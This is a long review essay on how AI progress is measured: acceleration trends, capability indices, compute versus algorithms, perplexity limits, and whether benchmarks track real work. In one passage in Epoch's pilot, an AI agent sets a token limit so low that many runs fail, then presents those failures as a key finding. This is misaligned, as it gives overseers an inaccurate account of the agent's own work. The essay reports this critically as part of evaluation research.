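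The result matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this condition imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. In the companion piece *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

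### A jump or a steeper line

Much of the disagreement about METR's chart concerns Mythos, a line of Anthropic models larger than its Opus models. If Mythos brought a one-off jump and progress then continued at the old speed, a bent line fitted to the data would still show acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a one-off jump could explain the results of the public models alone. It doesn't explain those of the unreleased models, which continue to improve faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

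dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways, including with public models only, with Opus models only and with no trend lines at all. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to allow researchers time to make use of the new model, it is 1.69 times the old one. Some of the unreleased models also appear to be versions of the same underlying model as a public release, in which case they add less evidence than the number of points suggests.

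The two descriptions are hard to tell apart after one year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep adds 28.5 points in the first year, and so does a jump of 4 points followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. After two years, the totals differ by only 4 points. A jump with no lasting change of slope would have to be 13.5 points to match the first year's gain, and the second year would then add only 15 points instead of 28.5. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone but can't distinguish between the first two cases.

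A jump could have ordinary causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Mythos might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Such an increase would have brought forward later progress, so the company could not keep up the pace. METR's finding on compute seems to rule out this last explanation, but dprkay wonders whether the finding applies only to the change of slope, not the jump.

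In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist splits the trend by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier did not double its speed twice. Anthropic's speedup may have been the delayed effect of large-scale training for reasoning, which nobody at the time attributed to AI doing research. This would explain the timing without AI having helped with the research. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the *current* acceleration, but METR's grounds for that view are redacted.

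METR later reported that progress had accelerated at OpenAI too, as measured by how well its models predict text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) again proposes that the company was catching up. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and when it succeeded, the research accumulated over that time took effect at once.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

All these speeds are in index points, which don't correspond to a fixed amount of anything outside the index. Test results can show that one model is ahead of another, but the size of the gap depends on the scale. The table follows an imaginary series of models that gains 10 index points a year for four years. The stretched index doubles every distance above 150. The last column gives the models' expected scores on an easy test with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.08.

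| Year | Index | Stretched index | Score on an easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 50% |
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 69% |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 83% |
| 3 | 160 | 170 | 92% |
| 4 | 170 | 190 | 96% |

Progress is steady on the index. On the stretched index, its speed doubles after the second year, and any test for a break would detect the change. On the easy test, the yearly gains shrink from 19 points to 4. If we convert the index to hours of human work with Ho and colleagues' formula, the models go from 8 minutes to 67 hours, with almost four-fifths of that gain in the last year. All of these scales rank the five models in the same order.

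Time horizons are a real example. The curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so if ability grew steadily, the time horizon would rise quickly across that range and more slowly afterwards. Someone who saw only the time horizons would report a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

Assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve leaves only the zero point and unit of the capability scale to convention. Neither affects the ratio of two speeds, so a 1.9-fold acceleration is the same in ECI points as in Ho and colleagues' original units. Under the same assumption, a speed of 6 ECI points a year means that a model's odds of success on WeirdML grow 1.6-fold annually, and 14 points a year means that they grow 3.1-fold.

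But the logistic curve is an assumption, and the scores do little to test it. The stretched index predicts exactly the same scores as the original if we bend the benchmarks' curves to match. For a benchmark that lies entirely above 150, halving the slope is enough, and the curve stays logistic. Only benchmarks that extend across 150 could reveal the stretching, because their curves would become lopsided. Slight lopsidedness would be easy to miss, because prediction errors are typically 10 percentage points and the ceilings are often uncertain. Ho and colleagues' straight-line alternative fitted equally well.

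Even a perfect logistic fit would show only that the scale is a simple way to describe benchmark scores. Ten points near the top might represent more research effort, or more useful work, than ten points near the bottom. dprkay also suggests that such indices may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to the benchmarks.

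Some comparisons stay the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. These include which model is better, when a company first reached a given level (and therefore how many months it was behind a competitor), and how long two companies each took to get from one given level to another. Rescaling changes the number of points between the two levels, but not the number of days each company took. The table uses release dates and scores from Epoch's data for public models.

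| Stretch of the index | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| About 142 to 147 | 120 days (o1 to o3) | 217 days (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| About 150 to 162 | 259 days (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro) | 197 days (Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5) |

Anthropic took almost twice as long as OpenAI over the lower stretch and about a quarter less time over the upper one. The choice of scale can't change which company was faster over each stretch, but errors of two or three points in the scores could, especially over the lower stretch, which is short. The results fit nostalgebraist's account, in which OpenAI sped up first and Anthropic later.

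These durations can't show whether Anthropic is moving faster than it used to, because that would require comparing its speed at different levels of capability. Anthropic's twofold threshold requires the same comparison, so whether the company has crossed it depends on the choice of scale as well as on the data.

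## Explaining progress by computing power, algorithms and prediction error

A trend line through capability scores shows how fast AI is improving but not why. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. The distinction matters for forecasts because a shortage of chips or electricity would slow the first more directly than the second. In 2015, Brundage proposed a model that included both, but did not fit it to data. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) had already estimated both, mostly for problems outside machine learning.

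### Chess, Go and other early evidence

The six fields were logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Where the data allowed, Grace measured total progress, estimated how much of it faster hardware alone would have produced, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

The best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. To estimate how much of this came from hardware, Grace needed to know how many points a program gains when its computer doubles in speed. In experiments from the 1970s, a program gained about 200 points for each extra level of moves it searched, which takes roughly six times the speed, so each doubling added about 77 points. Estimates on chess forums were 60 points per doubling. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware accounts for 30 to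 39 of the 50 points a year and algorithms for the other 11 to 20. But when a Swedish rating list upgraded its computers in 2008, the ratings implied only 0 to 30 points per doubling, which would leave at least 35 points a year for algorithms. Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress and called the estimates very noisy.

Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points at middle levels of play and fewer at higher levels, which again fits computing power accounting for about half of the improvement.

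Across the fields, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which means algorithms produced between a third and a half of the total. The fields were not a random sample, since Grace chose ones where progress is easy to measure, and some of the records came from people who wanted to show off fast progress. In factoring, the computing time behind each record had grown about ten-thousandfold in two decades, so Grace couldn't work out how much of the progress came from algorithms. The value of a better algorithm can also depend on the size of the problem. In competitions between programs for logic problems, newer programs running on the same hardware gained the most speed on the problems that had taken longest, and they were slower than the old programs on some very quick problems.

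### Dividing the credit in language models

Researchers now usually define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In the Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues measured it with this formula:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and k is the value of additional compute. Here, b is interpreted as the quality of the algorithms, but it includes every influence on capability other than the amount of training compute, such as data quality.

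Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in b, so it was estimated from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families, all Llama models from Meta, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. At that value, tenfold more compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 capability units, or about 9 ECI points.

With k fixed, they calculated b for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and C stays the same, ln F can fall by 0.297 / 0.168:

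yearly fall in compute needed = e^(0.297 / 0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6-fold

The answer changes a lot with the family that supplies k.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms (rise in b) | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.32 units | 0.30 units | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 units | 0.26 units | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
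| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.21 units | 0.40 units | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The full range therefore runs from 1, which means no algorithmic progress, to 50. The range is wide because k enters the calculation twice. With a smaller k, compute explains less of the past improvement, so b has to rise faster. The formula then divides that larger rise by the smaller k, and the exponential magnifies the result.

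The table also shows why compute and algorithms are hard to separate. All three rows fit a frontier that gains about 0.61 units a year while its training compute grows about 5.8-fold. The trend itself only requires that the two contributions add up to the total:

k × ln 5.8 + yearly rise in b = 0.61

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The data do not favour any one pair because compute and algorithms improved together, with no period of a few years in which only one of them did. The division of credit between compute and algorithms therefore depends entirely on a dozen Llama models.

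Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the estimate from Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. One possible explanation for the estimate is that extra compute raises ECI less at larger scales, in which case no single k is right. Within a family trained on the same amount of text, compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In the scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Llama 2's ECI rose by 19 points between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1's rose by 10 points between 8 and 70 billion, and by fewer than 3 between 70 and 405 billion. But the errors are large (the 90% interval for the biggest Llama 3.1 model runs from 115 to 131), so the smaller gains could be noise. Ho and colleagues assumed that k is the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

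They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which can be small, efficient models well below the frontier of capability. By this measure, the compute needed fell by a factor of 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

### Estimates from prediction error

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, had asked the same question without using benchmark scores. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size:

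loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can go below. A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To represent algorithmic progress, the researchers let each parameter and each word of training text count for more every year, and estimated the yearly increase from the data. In their preferred version, which set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from the data, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

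This is a 2.7-fold fall per year, compared with the sixfold fall in the Rosetta Stone study, but the intervals overlap. The 2024 study also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores benefit from later stages too, so we would expect a faster rate from them. The 2024 study cites a similar rate to its own in image recognition, where compute requirements halved every nine months.

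Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimated yearly rate gives a 22,000-fold saving from algorithms, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. However, no model in the data shows a saving anywhere near that large, and some of the improvements behind the estimate might help a very small model only a little, as with the logic problems in Grace's study.

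The researchers also calculated how much each factor reduced the loss. They averaged over every order in which the improvements could have arrived, because the same algorithm reduces the loss by different amounts in a small model and a large one. Compute accounted for 60–95% of the reduction and algorithms for 5–40%.

Experiments can separate the effects of computing power and algorithms more cleanly than statistics can. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained successive image-recognition designs and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, now took 44 times less compute. Repeating this with models as large as today's frontier systems would be enormously expensive, and results from small models may not apply to them. Even a perfect experiment could not fully separate the two causes, because researchers use compute to run the trials that lead to better algorithms.

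### Predicting a skill without knowing the inputs

A forecaster who wants to predict performance on a particular task can avoid much of this problem. The observational scaling laws of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto use two steps, shown here for a single component of capability:

capability = θ × ln(compute) + ν, where θ and ν differ between model families

score on a task = σ(w × capability + a), where w and a are the same for all families

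The first step allows developers to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The second assumes that equally capable models do equally well on the task, whoever made them. Researchers can therefore fit the second step to existing public models instead of training their own. The assumption fails if one developer has trained its models specifically for the task, and "Claudiness" suggests that such differences between developers can last.

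Ruan and colleagues also used the method on tasks where weak models score close to zero and stronger ones suddenly succeed. They found that scores on several of these tasks followed a smooth curve when plotted against capability, and they could predict the rise from the results of weaker models.

### When the scoring rule creates a jump

In 2022 researchers at Google and several other institutions called abilities "emergent" if small models lacked them, large models had them, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the small ones. Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers was one example. The next year, three researchers at Stanford argued that many of these jumps in ability came from how answers were scored.

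Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent and the model has a chance p of getting each one right, its chance of solving the problem is p^10. In the made-up example below, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of getting a step right by 2.718.

| Training compute | Each step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
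| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 100 | 88% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% |

If an evaluator gives credit for each correct step, the score rises most at the start and by smaller amounts afterwards, but if all ten steps must be correct, it barely rises at first and then climbs rapidly. On a test of 100 of these ten-step problems, the weakest model would score zero about nine times out of ten, so an evaluator could not predict the later rise from its results.

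The Stanford argument undermines the idea that a sudden rise in scores must reflect a sudden change inside the model. The rise still matters, because one wrong step ruins a calculation or a proof, and the correct steps may be of no use to the user. The argument also gives forecasters a reason to record partial credit while the strict score is still near zero.

Partial credit doesn't solve the problem for every test. On a multiple-choice question, the result depends on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability grew faster.

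### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, without any pass mark. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for every token in a text and averages the results:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the token that actually came next)

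Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 50% and 12.5%, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 0.69 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.16 and the perplexity is 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and lower is better.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. The test text is code from OpenAI's own software that the company kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour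 well enough.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. The second and third columns below follow from the first.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
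| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50% | Further transformative abilities expected |

The gain from 37% to 47% in nearly four years compounds over a long text, as in the ten-step problem. A passage of ten tokens becomes about ten times as likely, and a passage of a hundred tokens about ten billion times as likely.

The smooth scale doesn't show in advance which abilities will appear where. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this. The expectation for 0.68–0.70 is therefore much less certain than the measurements above it.

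A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a fixed compute limit allows steadily more capable models. Perplexity captures pretraining gains from both compute and algorithms. It therefore can't show which of the two produced a gain, and Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis.

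### What a perplexity figure depends on

Perplexity depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If a new scheme splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the whole text as well as before, the average prediction error per token rises by 11%, for example from 0.90 to 1.00. OpenAI changed its scheme between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the chart doesn't correct for this, it understates the progress between them.

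Prediction error also depends on the choice of text. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the usual practice of measuring perplexity on one mixed collection and tested models separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. Toby Ord has raised a similar concern about OpenAI's figures, because the test consists of code, which recent models train on more heavily.

Nobody knows the floor, E in the scaling law, for OpenAI's test. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 eliminated almost half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a quarter if it is 0.30.

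*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures and finds that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This does not mean that AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, yet their scores from Epoch AI differ by 26 ECI points. The earlier rate was so low partly because, in those years, OpenAI made most of its progress through work done after pretraining.

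### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists the figures Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's AECI.

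| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. At that rate, o3, whose loss is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, would score less than one point higher, but it scores 22 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

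These examples are striking, but Kaplan could choose which models to show. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of the effect across 19 reasoning models with published weights. Ivanov corrected for differences in how the models split text, then predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its loss before later training. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best scores among such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued without improvement in loss. Measuring loss on web pages or other text instead of code barely changed the result, which weakens Ord's concern.

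A cap on loss could then at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models. It may not, because the sample covers only 18 months and newer models tend to have lower loss, which makes the effects of loss and release date hard to separate, as with compute and algorithms. Companies under a cap would also have a stronger incentive to improve the later stages. Kaplan expects them to shift towards reinforcement learning and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

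Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the figure through their choice of training methods or test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to judge a subtler change, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

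Larsen and colleagues still support a limit. They think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test text, which would make the companies' figures comparable. They are more worried about unused algorithmic progress. Under a limit on loss alone, researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them in a large model. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capability could rise very quickly, perhaps almost to the level it would have reached without the limit.

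## Whether benchmark scores track real work

Prediction error, capability indices and time horizons all come from tests. Most people who use these numbers care about something outside the tests, such as whether a company could hand a week of its staff's work to an AI model.

### Construct validity

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A construct is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly, and Kearns treats a language model's capability as one. The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks and distinguishes several kinds of validity. The last column below applies each kind to a benchmark of software repairs.

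| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a reasonable measure? | The tasks are real bugs from real projects. |
| Content | Do the tasks cover every important part of the ability? | Not if programmers must also decide which bugs matter. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | Good models should also do well on other coding tests. |
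| Discriminant | Do scores differ from tests of other abilities? | Coding scores shouldn't just mirror history scores. |
| Criterion | Do scores predict an outcome outside the test? | The project's owners should accept the repairs. |

In one review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't clearly define it. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with error estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Many of the 445 are little used, so these figures don't show the quality of the few dozen benchmarks in a capability index.

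Capability indices have good convergent validity, since models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. But nearly all the benchmarks use self-contained tasks that are graded automatically, so scores would still rise together if models improved only at that kind of task. Only a test of criterion validity, which compares scores with results from outside the benchmarks, can show whether the scores track real work.

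### Why tests favour checkable work

Benchmark creators need tasks that a program can grade, that a model can start without weeks of background, and that are cheap enough to run hundreds of times. This rules out much of what people do at work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add that creators often choose tasks to separate new models from old ones rather than compare models with people.

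An automatic grader that scores a benchmark can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so developers train models on similar tasks. This training can raise scores even if no test question has leaked into the training data. Part of the gain may not carry over to real work, just as part of what a student gains by drilling for an entrance exam doesn't carry over to university.

Time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of 1 March 2026, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At around that time, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. A working month is about 170 hours, so even the low end of the estimate is about 14 times as long.

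Part of that difference comes from what counts as a long task. A large team of people who each worked for only a few hours, without knowing the whole project, could probably finish many jobs that are easy to check. One suggestion in the same discussion is to define a task's horizon as the shortest time each person could work and still get the task solved, given an unlimited supply of people. By that definition, many projects that would take one person months have a much shorter horizon.

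### Code that passes its tests

Software offers a direct check on criterion validity, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. For METR's March 2026 note *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get 50%.

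Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. Approval rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. They also rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less, though METR considered the evidence for this slower growth only suggestive. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Human contributors can normally revise their work after a review, but the models could not, so some of the rejected repairs may have needed only small changes.

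METR's page on time horizons reports the same pattern in METR's follow-up work. Agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

Test results may not show whether a model saves people time, because it may help with a job it cannot finish alone, or pass its tests but produce work that someone has to repair. METR measured how AI affected developers' speed in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

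The result is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but it is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed. The developers also knew their code thoroughly, whereas METR's time horizons compare models with newcomers.

METR repeated the study with newer models and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up and that the raw data probably understate the effect, because some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, rather than risk having to work without it.

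This kind of selection can hide much of an effect. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer withholds two-thirds of the tasks where AI saves 60%, the average among the remaining tasks is 22.5%. METR now considers the design unreliable, both because of this selection and because many developers run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

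### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete paid projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and product design. Freelancers had already completed each project, in about 29 hours on average. Human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent passed six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed four (1.7%).

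According to a reader's comment under Epoch's article, the common reasons for failure were work below a professional standard (45.6% of failures) and incomplete or malformed work (35.7%). The reader also notes that GPT-5 scored 57–58% on a broad set of cognitive tests.

The strict grading explains some of this contrast. If a project has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one with 83% probability, independently of the others, it meets all of them only 2.4% of the time. At 95% per requirement, the pass rate is 36%. An agent can therefore do mostly good work and still have a pass rate near zero, and that rate could rise quickly. The 2025 figures are also too old to describe current models.

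Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt to test AI on Epoch's own work. Researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them. In October 2026, Epoch tried again with six newer, leading models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help.

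Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The unmet 35% may also include the hardest requirements. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples to follow.

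Eleven tasks is a small sample. No passes in 11 attempts is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true pass rate of up to 24%. Epoch's work is also not typical of the whole economy. Epoch removed a twelfth task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks is sensible if the aim is to find out what remains to be automated, but it makes the models look weaker than they are on the work as a whole.

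A second round followed on 17 November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

### Naam's critique of the time horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons predicted from the ECI with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the models the two companies used, the predicted 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

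A second comparison uses the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. The index implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for that model, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the first comparison uses the same internal figures, its predictions are only six or seven hours. The choice of model therefore makes the ratios in the second comparison four times as large, and the smaller ratios in the first are fairer.

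Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a separate claim, because a constant 33-fold error would leave the doubling time unchanged, as would a shared error in METR's human times. If the error were constant, real work would lag the chart by five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate.

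### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on its internal use of AI. One of them, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes how an AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI published the follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the follow-up's success rates for tasks completed without human intervention, which allow a rough check of Naam's figures. The last two rows below use METR's logistic formula and place each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

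| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios are based on, so the low internal horizon is not an arithmetic error. But it measures something different from METR's horizon.

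One difference is that, under OpenAI's measure, a task doesn't count as completed without intervention if the researcher steps in at all, even to save time or change the request. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI says it has built a "research intern" that can handle tasks of a few days, but only under human direction. Researchers clearly find the agents' help useful. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays for each day of human labour, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that leading users spend up to $23,000 a day.

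The human times may differ even more. METR's testers are new to each project, and in its original study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix a handful of issues in METR's own software. OpenAI says only that its estimates refer to the time "a human" would take. If they are for a researcher who already knows the code, that factor alone would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7, but it would not reduce it if they are for a newcomer.

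Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. If both kinds of task took people equally long, the October curve would imply a 39-fold difference in horizons, about as large as the gap Naam found between the index and OpenAI's work as a whole.

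Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October. The figure is similar to OpenAI's, but this is good evidence of a general gap only if the two companies estimate human times and treat interventions similarly.

### Three replies to Naam

One of Naam's three objections to the critique is that the ECI may be a poor basis for predicting time horizons. The conversion does extrapolate a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to much shorter tasks, but a comparison that doesn't use the ECI gives a similar result. METR directly measured GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures imply.

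Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. But such a lead could not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI and Google with predictions for their own models. It could explain some of the larger ratios, but probably not much. A 33-fold difference in horizon corresponds to about 23 ECI points, and in October the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 169, with Google's at 166.

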